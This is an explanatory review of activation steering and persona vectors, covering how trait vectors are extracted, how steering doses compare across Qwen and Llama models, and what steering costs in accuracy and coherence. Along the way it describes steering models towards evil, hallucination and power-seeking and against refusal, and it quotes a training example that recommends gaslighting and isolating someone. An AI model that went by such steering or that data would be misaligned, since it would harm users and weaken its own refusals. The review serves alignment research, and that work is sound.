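# Activation steering of character traits: capability costs and generalization across traits and models

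## Steering vectors, persona vectors and how their effects are scored

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally. A researcher adds a chosen list of numbers, called the steering vector, at one point in the computation rather than rewording the prompt. Researchers first used the technique for properties such as truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of harmful requests, and more recently for character traits.

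The best-known work on traits is Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which introduced a method for automatically producing a steering vector from a trait's name and description. The experiments used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Steering the models after training reduced their general ability somewhat, while steering during training reduced it almost not at all, at least on one benchmark.

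That leaves open how much steering reduces accuracy and text quality beyond one benchmark. It also leaves open whether findings from three traits in two small models hold for other traits, other model families and larger models. The two questions need different experiments, and a reassuring result on one would not answer the other.

### Layers, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and gives each a number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a long vector. Each layer of the model then updates the vector, using information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary,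 picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Steering usually acts on the residual stream because anything added there becomes part of the input to every later layer.

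The layers' own settings, called weights, come from training. In the first stage, the model learns only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a large Llama model at this stage receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller and more selective set of examples and changes the weights. Models with "Instruct" in their names have been fine-tuned. Ordinary steering doesn't change the weights, so anyone can switch it off.

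### From a trait description to a vector

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used the persona-vector method for an interface that shows people what personality their chatbot instructions are likely to produce. They studied a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and included empathy among the traits.

A second model, Claude Haiku 3.5, first wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message). One prompt in a pair asked for deep understanding and compassion, while the other asked for detachment and told the model to treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. Claude also wrote 40 situations likely to bring out the trait, such as a close friend losing a job. The Llama model responded to each situation under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 responses.

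A system prompt does not guarantee the behaviour it asks for, so a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. Karny and colleagues kept a response to an empathy prompt only if it scored above 50, and a response to a detachment prompt only if it scored below 50. For each response they kept, they recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the response's tokens. Then they averaged over all responses in each group and subtracted one mean from the other. Lambert gives the same recipe as a formula. With slightly simpler symbols, the persona vector at layer ℓ is

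$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell,\text{trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell,\text{opposite}}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell,g} = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{k=1}^{n_g}\mathbf{a}_{\ell,g,k}$$

Here $g$ is either group of kept responses, $n_g$ is the number of responses in it, and $\mathbf{a}_{\ell,g,k}$ is the token-averaged activation of its $k$-th response. Both groups answer the same questions, so topic and grammar should largely cancel in the subtraction, but any other difference between the groups stays in the vector. For example, if empathetic answers are also longer or hedge more, the "empathy" vector will partly encode length or hedging.

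The recipe yields one vector per layer, and researchers normally keep the one that steers most strongly. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studied altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, selected layer 20 of 28.

Studies also filter responses differently. The games study kept a question only when the positive response scored at least 50 and its negative partner scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait, also had the judge score coherence, and discarded anything under 50 on either scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran the procedure on 240 traits, with 2,400 responses on each side, and dropped traits whose opposing prompts too rarely produced a gap of 50 points. That last filter is sensible, but it means that traits prompting cannot bring out never get a vector, so surveys of steerable traits start from a favourable sample.

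Much of the evidence on capability loss comes from an older method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied it to seven behaviours in four models. Like the persona method, CAA subtracts activations, but it uses ready-made pairs of opposing answers to the same question and takes the activation at the position of the answer. The persona method averages activations over a whole response that the model wrote. The two methods therefore produce different vectors for a trait such as sycophancy, and a capability loss measured with one vector is only indirect evidence about the other.

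### Adding the vector

The basic intervention is a single addition to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the stream before the change, $\mathbf{h}'$ is the stream after it, and α is the coefficient. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. For the "evil" vector, Lambert describes slightly worse ethical advice at α = 0.5 and enthusiastically harmful content at α = 2.5. The operating point is the combination of layer and coefficient.

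Studies that use the same formula can add the vector at different tokens. The persona-vector method adds it at every token the model generates. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of moral judgments, Shi (2026) added it only at the last token of the prompt. Adding the vector at several hundred tokens creates more chances to disrupt the text than adding it once.

Steering vectors have two main uses. Inference-time steering applies the vector while the model generates its answers. Preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, applies it during fine-tuning. When the training data would teach the model an unwanted trait, the researcher adds that trait's vector throughout training and removes it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already moves the model toward the trait, so training doesn't need to change the weights to do so.

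The difference affects what a benchmark result means. Inference-time steering is tested with the vector applied, and any loss disappears when the vector is removed. With preventative steering, the model is tested after steering has stopped, so the benchmark can detect only the effects that the altered training left in the weights. A small loss on MMLU after preventative steering is therefore evidence about the training method, and doesn't show that a deployed model can be steered strongly without losing capability.

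### Relative dose

A steering coefficient can be interpreted only alongside the length of the vector it multiplies and the length of the residual stream to which that vector is added. Both lengths vary a great deal. At the layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied, the residual stream was 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in the older models GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Within a single model, it grew 3.1- to 8.8-fold from the first of those layers to the last.

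The remedy is to divide one length by the other. Raj defines a relative strength, here called the relative dose:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{r}$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ is the length of the steering vector and $r$ the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. A dose of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as the stream. If it lies at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%. A dose of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%.

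Shi's experiments show that comparing raw coefficients across models can be very misleading. Shi scaled every steering vector to length 1, so the coefficient was the length of the push. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual stream at layer 10 had a length of about 430, so a coefficient of 60 gave a dose of 0.14, or 14% of the stream's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a coefficient of 2 gave the same dose. That coefficient would have given a thirtieth of the dose in Qwen. Shi attributes the Qwen stream's large length to the 4-bit compression of the model's weights, but the Llama weights were compressed the same way, so compression cannot be the whole explanation. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) also needed larger coefficients for Qwen than for Llama when they steered verb tense and aspect, with ranges of 100 to 250 for Qwen and 5 to 25 for Llama.

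The same coefficient can produce different doses even within one model family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared Qwen3 models of different sizes without normalizing the steering vectors. The ratio of the vector's norm to the residual stream's norm ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to model size, so a coefficient of 2 meant a dose of 0.24 in one model and 0.54 in another. Larger models looked easier to steer when the study used raw coefficients, a fixed layer and a simple readout, but correcting any one of these choices removed the trend.

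Relative dose is still an average that hides differences between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that one coefficient turns some tokens' activations further than others, depending on their length and direction before steering. They found that length varies far more in Google's Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) partly corrects for this by scaling the steering to each token's own activation. Equal doses can also have different effects. When Raj replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same length, the target behaviour barely changed.

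### Measures of effect and cost

To score trait expression, a second model, the same kind of judge used in extraction, reads a response and rates the trait, usually from 0 to 100. The score measures whether steering had its intended effect, not whether the response was useful, and it depends on the judge. Raj, who used a 0–4 scale for free text, did not check the judge's ratings against human ones.

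To score coherence, a judge rates whether the response is intelligible and well formed. Some studies score fluency, the smoothness of the language, separately. Trait and coherence scores should be read together, because stronger steering tends to raise the trait score and lower coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows how much the trait score depends on the coherence level chosen for the comparison. With coherence held at 80, ordinary difference-of-means steering gave Qwen2.5-7B an average trait score of 74.8. The score was 34.8 when coherence was held at the level the same model reached when prompted to show the trait.

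Coherence and fluency do not measure whether an answer is true. Raj gives an example in which Llama 3.1, steered towards hallucination, answered a question with a false premise about American holidays. The model replied that Americans get longer paid vacations than people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. This claim is false, but the sentence is grammatical and answers the question.

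Automatic checks are cheaper than judges. Klerings and colleagues counted an output as degenerate if it lacked a verb or repeated itself too much, and they also tracked perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

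Researchers compute perplexity on two kinds of text. The first is fixed human writing, often Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collections, where a rise shows that steering has made the model worse at predicting text in general. Aparin and Gaintseva used 200 such passages and reported perplexity as a ratio to the unsteered model's, which is sensible because perplexities from models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly. But a model steered to be flippant ought to predict encyclopaedia prose a little worse even if nothing is broken. The second kind is the model's own output, where perplexity can miss a change of subject. Klerings and colleagues asked Llama for a single sentence and got one about a sunset over the ocean. When they steered it towards the present tense, it introduced itself as a 25-year-old vegetarian. The sentence was fluent and in the right tense, and their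 automatic metrics did not detect a problem.

The measures sometimes agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and found that stronger uniform steering raised cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) and lowered the judge's coherence ratings.

MMLU, the benchmark behind the claim about preventative steering, consists of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. In many set-ups, the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. Steering can therefore make the right answer much less probable without changing the score, as long as it remains the most probable option. Aparin and Gaintseva used 300 questions, which leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way for a model that answers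 about 65% correctly. Comparing the steered and unsteered model on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but a loss of one point would still be hard to detect.

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems that require the model to write out its working before giving a number. An early mistake can make the final answer wrong, so the test is sensitive to damage that builds up over a response. It measures only arithmetic reasoning, not qualities such as tone or relevance. It is also slow to run, so researchers are tempted to use small samples. Raj used 64 problems, so each one was worth about 1.6 percentage points.

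Both benchmarks are old and public, and Lambert warns that test questions often leak into training data. Comparing the same model with and without steering removes part of that problem. It may not remove all of it, because steering that disrupts the model's reasoning could leave memorised answers intact.

Raj's results differ widely between measures. He chose coefficients that kept estimated losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within three percentage points. At those settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, though the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. Llama 3.1's free-text answers were still running after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these answers before the judge scored the rest,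 which keeps them from distorting the comparison but leaves the worst failures out of the average ratings.

### Carry-over and spillover

A steering result carries over if it also holds for a trait, model or size other than the one it was found for. One such result might be that a certain dose changes sycophancy with a tolerable loss of capability. Testing carry-over means repeating the procedure rather than reusing the vector. A Qwen2.5-7B vector has 3,584 numbers, so it cannot be added to a Llama stream of 4,096, and Raj extracted new vectors in each of his four models.

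Spillover happens inside one model, when steering one behaviour changes another. Braun explains it by entangled directions: if the vectors for two features are not at right angles, moving along one also moves the model along the other. An example he cites is steering towards positive sentiment, which also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Raj measured spillover directly, as

$$T_{i\to j} = B_j^{(i)} - B_j^{(0)}$$

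the score for behaviour $j$ while steering behaviour $i$, minus its score with no steering. He held the relative dose at 0.20 throughout, so that a difference between models or layers could not come merely from a harder push.

The literature uses "transfer" both for a vector's effect on other traits and for steering that still works in a new setting, so the two are easy to confuse. Raj, for example, uses the word for the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour, and also for sycophancy steering that still works on a new subject. The two can vary independently, since a method might work in every model tested and still disrupt several other traits in each.

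The distinction between spillover and capability cost is less clear, and it depends on the trait. Raj's hallucination vectors also shifted scores in the intended direction in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A worse TruthfulQA score under steering towards hallucination reflects the trait itself, whereas a worse GSM8K score under sycophancy steering counts as a capability cost because the problems involve no user to flatter.

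## Why steering could damage a model, and why it might work for one trait and not another

Most steering research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two tenets of the hypothesis from a 2024 update by Anthropic's Chris Olah. "Composition as addition" means the activation for feedback in an informal style is the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informal style. "Intensity as scaling" means a longer vector represents more of the feature, or more confidence that it is present.

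If this holds for character traits, steering along one trait's direction should leave the other traits unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) traces this prediction to Park and colleagues' (2024) formal version of the hypothesis, in which concepts that don't logically interfere with each other can have perpendicular directions. Steering should then be stable and lossless. The directions are perpendicular under a "causal inner product", a special way of measuring angles, so two vectors that are perpendicular in the ordinary sense may still interfere.

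The hypothesis also suggests that one recipe should serve any trait. Suppose a researcher has pairs of activations, $\mathbf{a}_i^+$ with the trait and $\mathbf{a}_i^-$ without it, and wants the single shift that brings the second set as close as possible to the first. The answer is the mean difference:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{v}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\mathbf{a}_i^-+\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{a}_i^+\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{a}_i^+-\mathbf{a}_i^-)$$

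*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) offers a theorem to this effect. The formula does not depend on the trait. But the best constant shift can still be a poor one, because an average may be far from most individual cases.

### Overlapping directions

In Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular. A model trained on a large part of the internet presumably represents more concepts than that. The Cylindrical paper illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions, where they can't all be perpendicular.

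Suppose the unit directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ have a cosine of 0.3, and a researcher adds 4 units along $\mathbf{u}$. The projection on $\mathbf{w}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+4\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+4\times0.3=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+1.2$$

If $\mathbf{u}$ were agreeableness and $\mathbf{w}$ sycophancy, the steering would unintentionally move the model 1.2 units towards sycophancy. Subtracting $1.2\mathbf{w}$ would cancel this and leave a push of 3.64 along $\mathbf{u}$. Researchers can correct only for the neighbouring directions they know about, and nobody has looked for thousands of others.

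Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the same push would produce a movement of only 0.06. Overlap between related traits is therefore a bigger concern than chance overlap. Later layers may ignore a movement of 1.2 or react strongly to it, so the movement alone does not establish spillover. How well cosine predicts spillover in a real model has to be measured.

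### Tokens that needed no correction

Steering every token by the same amount can also do damage, even when traits don't overlap. In a hypothetical 200-token answer, 20 tokens are flattery and have a projection of 5 on the sycophancy direction, while the other 180 have a projection of 1. Subtracting 4 from every projection lowers the flattering tokens to 1, as intended, but it also lowers the others, such as "the" or a digit in a sum, to −3. The later layers may rarely have received such values in training, and any bad token that results becomes part of the input for the next one.

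Averaging over whole responses can make this worse. If a trait raises the projection by 4 on only a tenth of the tokens, the mean difference is 0.4. The researcher needs a coefficient of 10 to move the relevant tokens by 4, which also moves every other token by 4. Some newer methods vary the steering strength from token to token for this reason.

The effects of strong steering are also harder to predict. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that the error in a linear approximation of steering grows with the square of the coefficient. Quadrupling the coefficient therefore makes the unpredicted part of the effect about 16 times larger. That part is unintended, though not necessarily harmful.

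*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) considers concepts whose representations lie along a curve. Steering along the curve moves the model's output smoothly from the starting distribution to the target. The paper cites earlier work showing that steering in a straight line can match the average of the target distribution while leaving the rest of its shape unconstrained. If character traits behave the same way, a model steered in a straight line could reach the intended trait score on average and still produce strange text.

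### Why traits could differ

Braun applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering a behaviour was more reliable when the activation differences from its individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when its positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

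A made-up example shows why agreement among pairs matters. Suppose the trait raises the activation along some axis by 1 in six of ten pairs and lowers it by 1 in the other four. The mean difference is +0.2, so steering with it pushes four of the ten cases the wrong way, and a larger coefficient pushes them further. Averaging the differences produces a vector even though the pairs share no common direction. Braun's measures are useful because researchers can compute them before steering. However, they come from multiple-choice questions in one older model, so they are a weaker guide to open-ended traits.

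Curved representations may also explain why steering works better for some traits than others. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared a nonlinear method with straight pushes on four behaviours. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the nonlinear method shifted power-seeking by 47%, against 16% for a straight push, and self-awareness by 24%, against 14%. The straight push did slightly better on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. In a second model, straight pushes shifted behaviour by only 0.6% to 2.9%, while the nonlinear method made its largest gain on corrigibility, shifting it by 93.4%. If geometry explains these differences, it varies by model as well as by trait, so a trait that is easy to steer in Llama may be harder to steer in another model.

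### A toy model of preventative steering

Preventative steering needs a separate explanation, because the vector is gone by the time anyone uses the model. The following toy model is an illustration and doesn't come from an experiment. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of $b$ along the trait vector, and that the researcher adds $\alpha$ during training. The weights then need to learn only the difference:

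$$\Delta=b-\alpha$$

Once the researcher removes the vector, $\Delta$ is all that remains.

| Shift the data require ($b$) | Steering during training ($\alpha$) | Shift left after removal ($\Delta$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | The model has learned part of the trait |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | The trait is where it was before training |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | The model has moved away from the trait |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | Harmless data have moved the model away from the trait |

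The last row is a practical problem because fine-tuning data are usually a mixture and nobody knows $b$ in advance. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples requires a shift of $b$, the others require none, and the weights can learn only one constant shift. The least-squares shift is then $pb-\alpha$. If a fifth of the examples require a shift of 5, steering at 1 cancels the trait exactly. Steering at 5, the right amount for the bad examples alone, leaves the model at −4.

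A trait score could miss this overcorrection. A model that already scores near 0 for "evil" can't score much lower, so the effect of steering too far would have to appear elsewhere, perhaps as needless refusals. A model steered too far from sycophancy might contradict users who are right. MMLU doesn't test for either behavior.

The toy model assumes that a change in the weights can have the same effect as an added vector. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to get stuck in loops, by editing its weights directly. Wang and colleagues showed that the edit was equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength linear in the current activations. Replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W+\mathbf{v}\mathbf{s}^\top$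 changes its output for an input $\mathbf{x}$ by $(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$.

The example is simplified, because weights can make the shift depend on the input. Instead of one average shift, fine-tuning could produce $-\alpha$ on harmless prompts and $b-\alpha$ on harmful ones. Training could also make the later layers insensitive to the added vector. The vector would then contribute nothing, and the model would have to learn the trait through a mechanism that the steering doesn't affect.

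### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt tested the two tenets of the linear representation hypothesis on common language models and ordinary steering goals. Hewitt used gradient descent, rather than subtracting mean activations, to find vectors that made the desired responses more likely. The objective included a KL penalty, which discourages large changes in the model's predictions. One of the four tasks was to make the model's answers negative in tone. A typical prompt was a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

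In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ and four coefficients, each of which steered the model towards a different task and only that task. Changing the coefficient therefore changed which task the model was steered towards, rather than the intensity of one behaviour. In the second, Hewitt trained one vector for each of two tasks, and adding the vectors steered the model towards an unrelated third task instead of a combination of the original two.

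Normalization may help explain the first result. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so adding a longer steering vector mainly turns the stream further towards that vector. At a relative dose of 3, a vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 72 degrees, compared with 11 degrees at a dose of 0.2. The later layers are nonlinear, so they can respond quite differently to these two angles.

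The experiments refute the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every steering direction has one meaning and the vector's length sets only how strongly it applies. They don't refute the weak version, in which some features are linear, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. They also don't show that persona vectors change meaning with length. Hewitt searched a very high-dimensional space for vectors that do, and finding some doesn't show that they are common.

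Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimized vectors are unnatural, and replies that mean differences are odd objects too and that gradient-trained vectors steer better with less loss of quality. Hewitt also invites anyone who relies on naturalness to define it. That is a fair challenge to claims about how models represent concepts, but it matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether raising a sycophancy vector's coefficient from 1 to 2 strengthens the same effect, because the researcher can test the vector at both settings.

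*From Weights to Activations* (2026) also defends steering on practical grounds, arguing that it doesn't need perfect linearity, only places in the model where adding a vector has predictable effects. On that view, researchers have to test each trait and steering strength separately, because success with "evil" at one strength is not a reason to expect success with another trait, or even with "evil" at twice the strength.

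### Many vectors for one trait

It is tempting to treat a vector that works as the model's own representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour alone can't justify this, because steering vectors are not identifiable: many different vectors produce the same output. Their proof starts from the logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and treats the effect of steering on them as linear:

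$$\mathbf{o}\approx\mathbf{o}_0+\alpha J\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_0$ holds the unsteered logits, and the matrix $J$ contains how much each logit changes with each number in the residual stream. If a nonzero vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ satisfies $J\mathbf{v}_0=0$, adding any multiple of it to $\mathbf{v}$ does not change the logits, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $\mathbf{v}$. For example, in a two-number stream where later layers use only the first number, (1, 0) and (1, 5) have identical effects, although (1, 5) is about five times as long and so has about five times the relative dose.

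The argument assumes that later layers ignore some directions, but there is little evidence that they do. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so in principle $J$ can register every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts and found about 60 important directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 prompts with one activation each can't reveal more than 200 directions in any model. Measuring how activations vary also doesn't show which directions later layers ignore, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify a connection between the two.

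Their main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector. Classifier scores for the traits differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, the random vector had a length of 1, while the steering vector kept its natural length. If the steering vector was much longer, the result shows only that adding a relatively small vector has little effect.

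Another test added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, and these clearly changed the logits. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more. This is expected, because a replacement removes one vector and adds another. If the two changes are roughly perpendicular, the total for formality in Llama should be about 135 by Pythagoras's theorem, and the measured value was 136.6.

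Better evidence supports the looser claim that quite different vectors can produce similar behaviour. Braun used seven types of prompt to extract vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. A researcher writing as jacob g w reported in 2024 that several steering vectors at right angles to one another could trigger very similar behaviour.

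In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether vectors for 950 concepts contained the matching features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a few recognizable parts. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and the vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to them. The autoencoder may have described some concepts badly, so the mismatch may not be entirely due to the vectors.

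A trait may not have a single representation. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models at the same strength during questionnaires about risk and during risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behavior. A "risk-taking" vector extracted from self-descriptions could therefore change a model's answers about its character much more than its choices.

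Two vectors that produce the same sycophancy score can still differ in how they affect capabilities such as arithmetic or fluency, which that score doesn't measure. If they produce the same logits on every prompt, they also produce the same MMLU score.

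## Experiments on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in small Qwen and Llama models

Runjin Chen and four colleagues developed persona vectors in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Anthropic reports that besides their three main traits, they experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Karny and colleagues later applied the same method to empathy. In Chen's version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 40 questions for each trait, and Qwen or Llama answered each question ten times under each prompt, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary for engineers.

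In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested every fourth layer to find the best one. In Qwen, they chose layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama, they chose layer 16 for all three traits.

To test whether steering could prevent a trait, the team also needed training data that would cause it. Some datasets displayed the trait openly. In the severe "evil" set, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting them and cutting them off from other people. Other datasets contained only mistakes, for example in school mathematics. To the researchers' surprise, training on those wrong answers also made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

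The figures here come from a blogger's text description of Anthropic's chart, and they are rough because the description looks machine-written. Training on the severe evil data produced an evil score of about 90. Inference-time steering at a coefficient of 2.5 brought the score close to zero, while preventative steering at a coefficient of 5 still left it at about 20. The severe hallucination data were the hardest to counteract with either method.

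The team also tried concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the trait's direction from the activations during training. It worked for evil and sycophancy but much less well for hallucination. The researchers suspect this is because the model's activations normally point away from evil and sycophancy, so setting those projections to zero pushes the model towards those traits, much as preventative steering does. Its projection on the hallucination vector is already near zero, so removing it changes little.

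### The disputed MMLU graph

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. One reader doubted that the results supported this. The reader wrote that, on the evil graph, a coefficient of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90 to about 50 but also cut MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so that drop would remove about a quarter of the model's margin over chance.

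The chart has a row of graphs for each method, and the reader didn't say which row the evil scores came from. The scores fit the inference-time row, where evil was near zero by a coefficient of 2.5. But *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the preventative experiment in Qwen and got evil scores of 63.3 at a coefficient of 1 and 44.5 at 1.5, and the scores from the chart fit these results almost as well.

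The MMLU loss is better evidence that the reader was looking at inference-time steering. Anthropic's caption mentions degraded capabilities only for that method. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured MMLU at coefficients from 0 to 3, and preventative steering changed the score by at most 2.1 points within any sweep. They tested sycophancy and hallucination, but not evil.

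It is harder to tell which model the graph shows. The starting accuracy of 58% is close to the scores of Tang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models (58.0% to 62.9%) and well below the 70% or so of their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models. But the line on the graph is an average over models trained on several datasets, and the datasets full of wrong answers could have lowered the average for Qwen.

The team came closest to replying when someone else asked whether preventative steering would do more harm on normal data. They had tried it while training on correct medical advice, using the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0. MMLU accuracy was 72.4% before training, 72.3% after training with steering, and 68.8% after the same training without steering. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both trained models. These results support the claim about preventative steering but don't explain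 the graph.

If the reader's numbers come from the inference-time row, they are compatible with Anthropic's claim and quantify a loss that Anthropic describes only in words. Eight points is a large loss for removing less than half of the trait. However, readings by eye vary. The blogger thought that suppressing the traits had improved MMLU, while the text description mentions slight declines.

### Stable MMLU scores and collapsing text

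Izawa and colleagues found that inference-time steering of the same two models lowered MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for any trait except hallucination. They added and subtracted vectors for the three main traits and for humour, passion and a chronically helpless character they call "loser".

MMLU scores stayed stable even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent, so a stable score is weak evidence that a steered model still writes properly. Adding a trait made coherence collapse sooner and more steeply than subtracting one, although in Qwen perplexity worsened about equally in both directions. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

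Chen's team found a larger MMLU loss from inference-time steering than Izawa and colleagues did, which may be because the two groups steered different models. Izawa and colleagues steered the original models, whereas Chen's team steered models it had already trained on harmful data. Such training can damage a model by itself, and removing the trait it instils requires stronger steering.

The two models also differ in how strongly they can express a trait before their text deteriorates. In *Steer Like the LLM*, ordinary mean-difference steering with coherence held at 80 gave average trait scores of 49.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 for Qwen. The paper's own method, which imitates the effect of a prompt, gave 99.1 for Llama and 87.2 for Qwen, so Llama's earlier low score came largely from the steering method.

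Izawa and colleagues blame the use of the residual stream, because a vector taken from it can pick up unrelated material from earlier layers. They traced much of the persona signal to three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) in a single layer of each model. Steering only those heads gave the best trade-off between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score achievable while keeping coherence at 80 or above rose from 17.8 to 60.7. The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked better.

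### Learning new facts

Chen's team ran a follow-up to look for costs beyond MMLU. A true fact a model has never encountered resembles an invented one, because nothing the model has learned supports either. Training on new facts could therefore teach the model those facts or make it generally more willing to state things it has no basis for.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 1,000 facts from after December 2023 and rephrased each as 20 short conversations. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations, then asked it about each fact in new words. They steered every layer at once, so their coefficients aren't comparable with those from single-layer studies.

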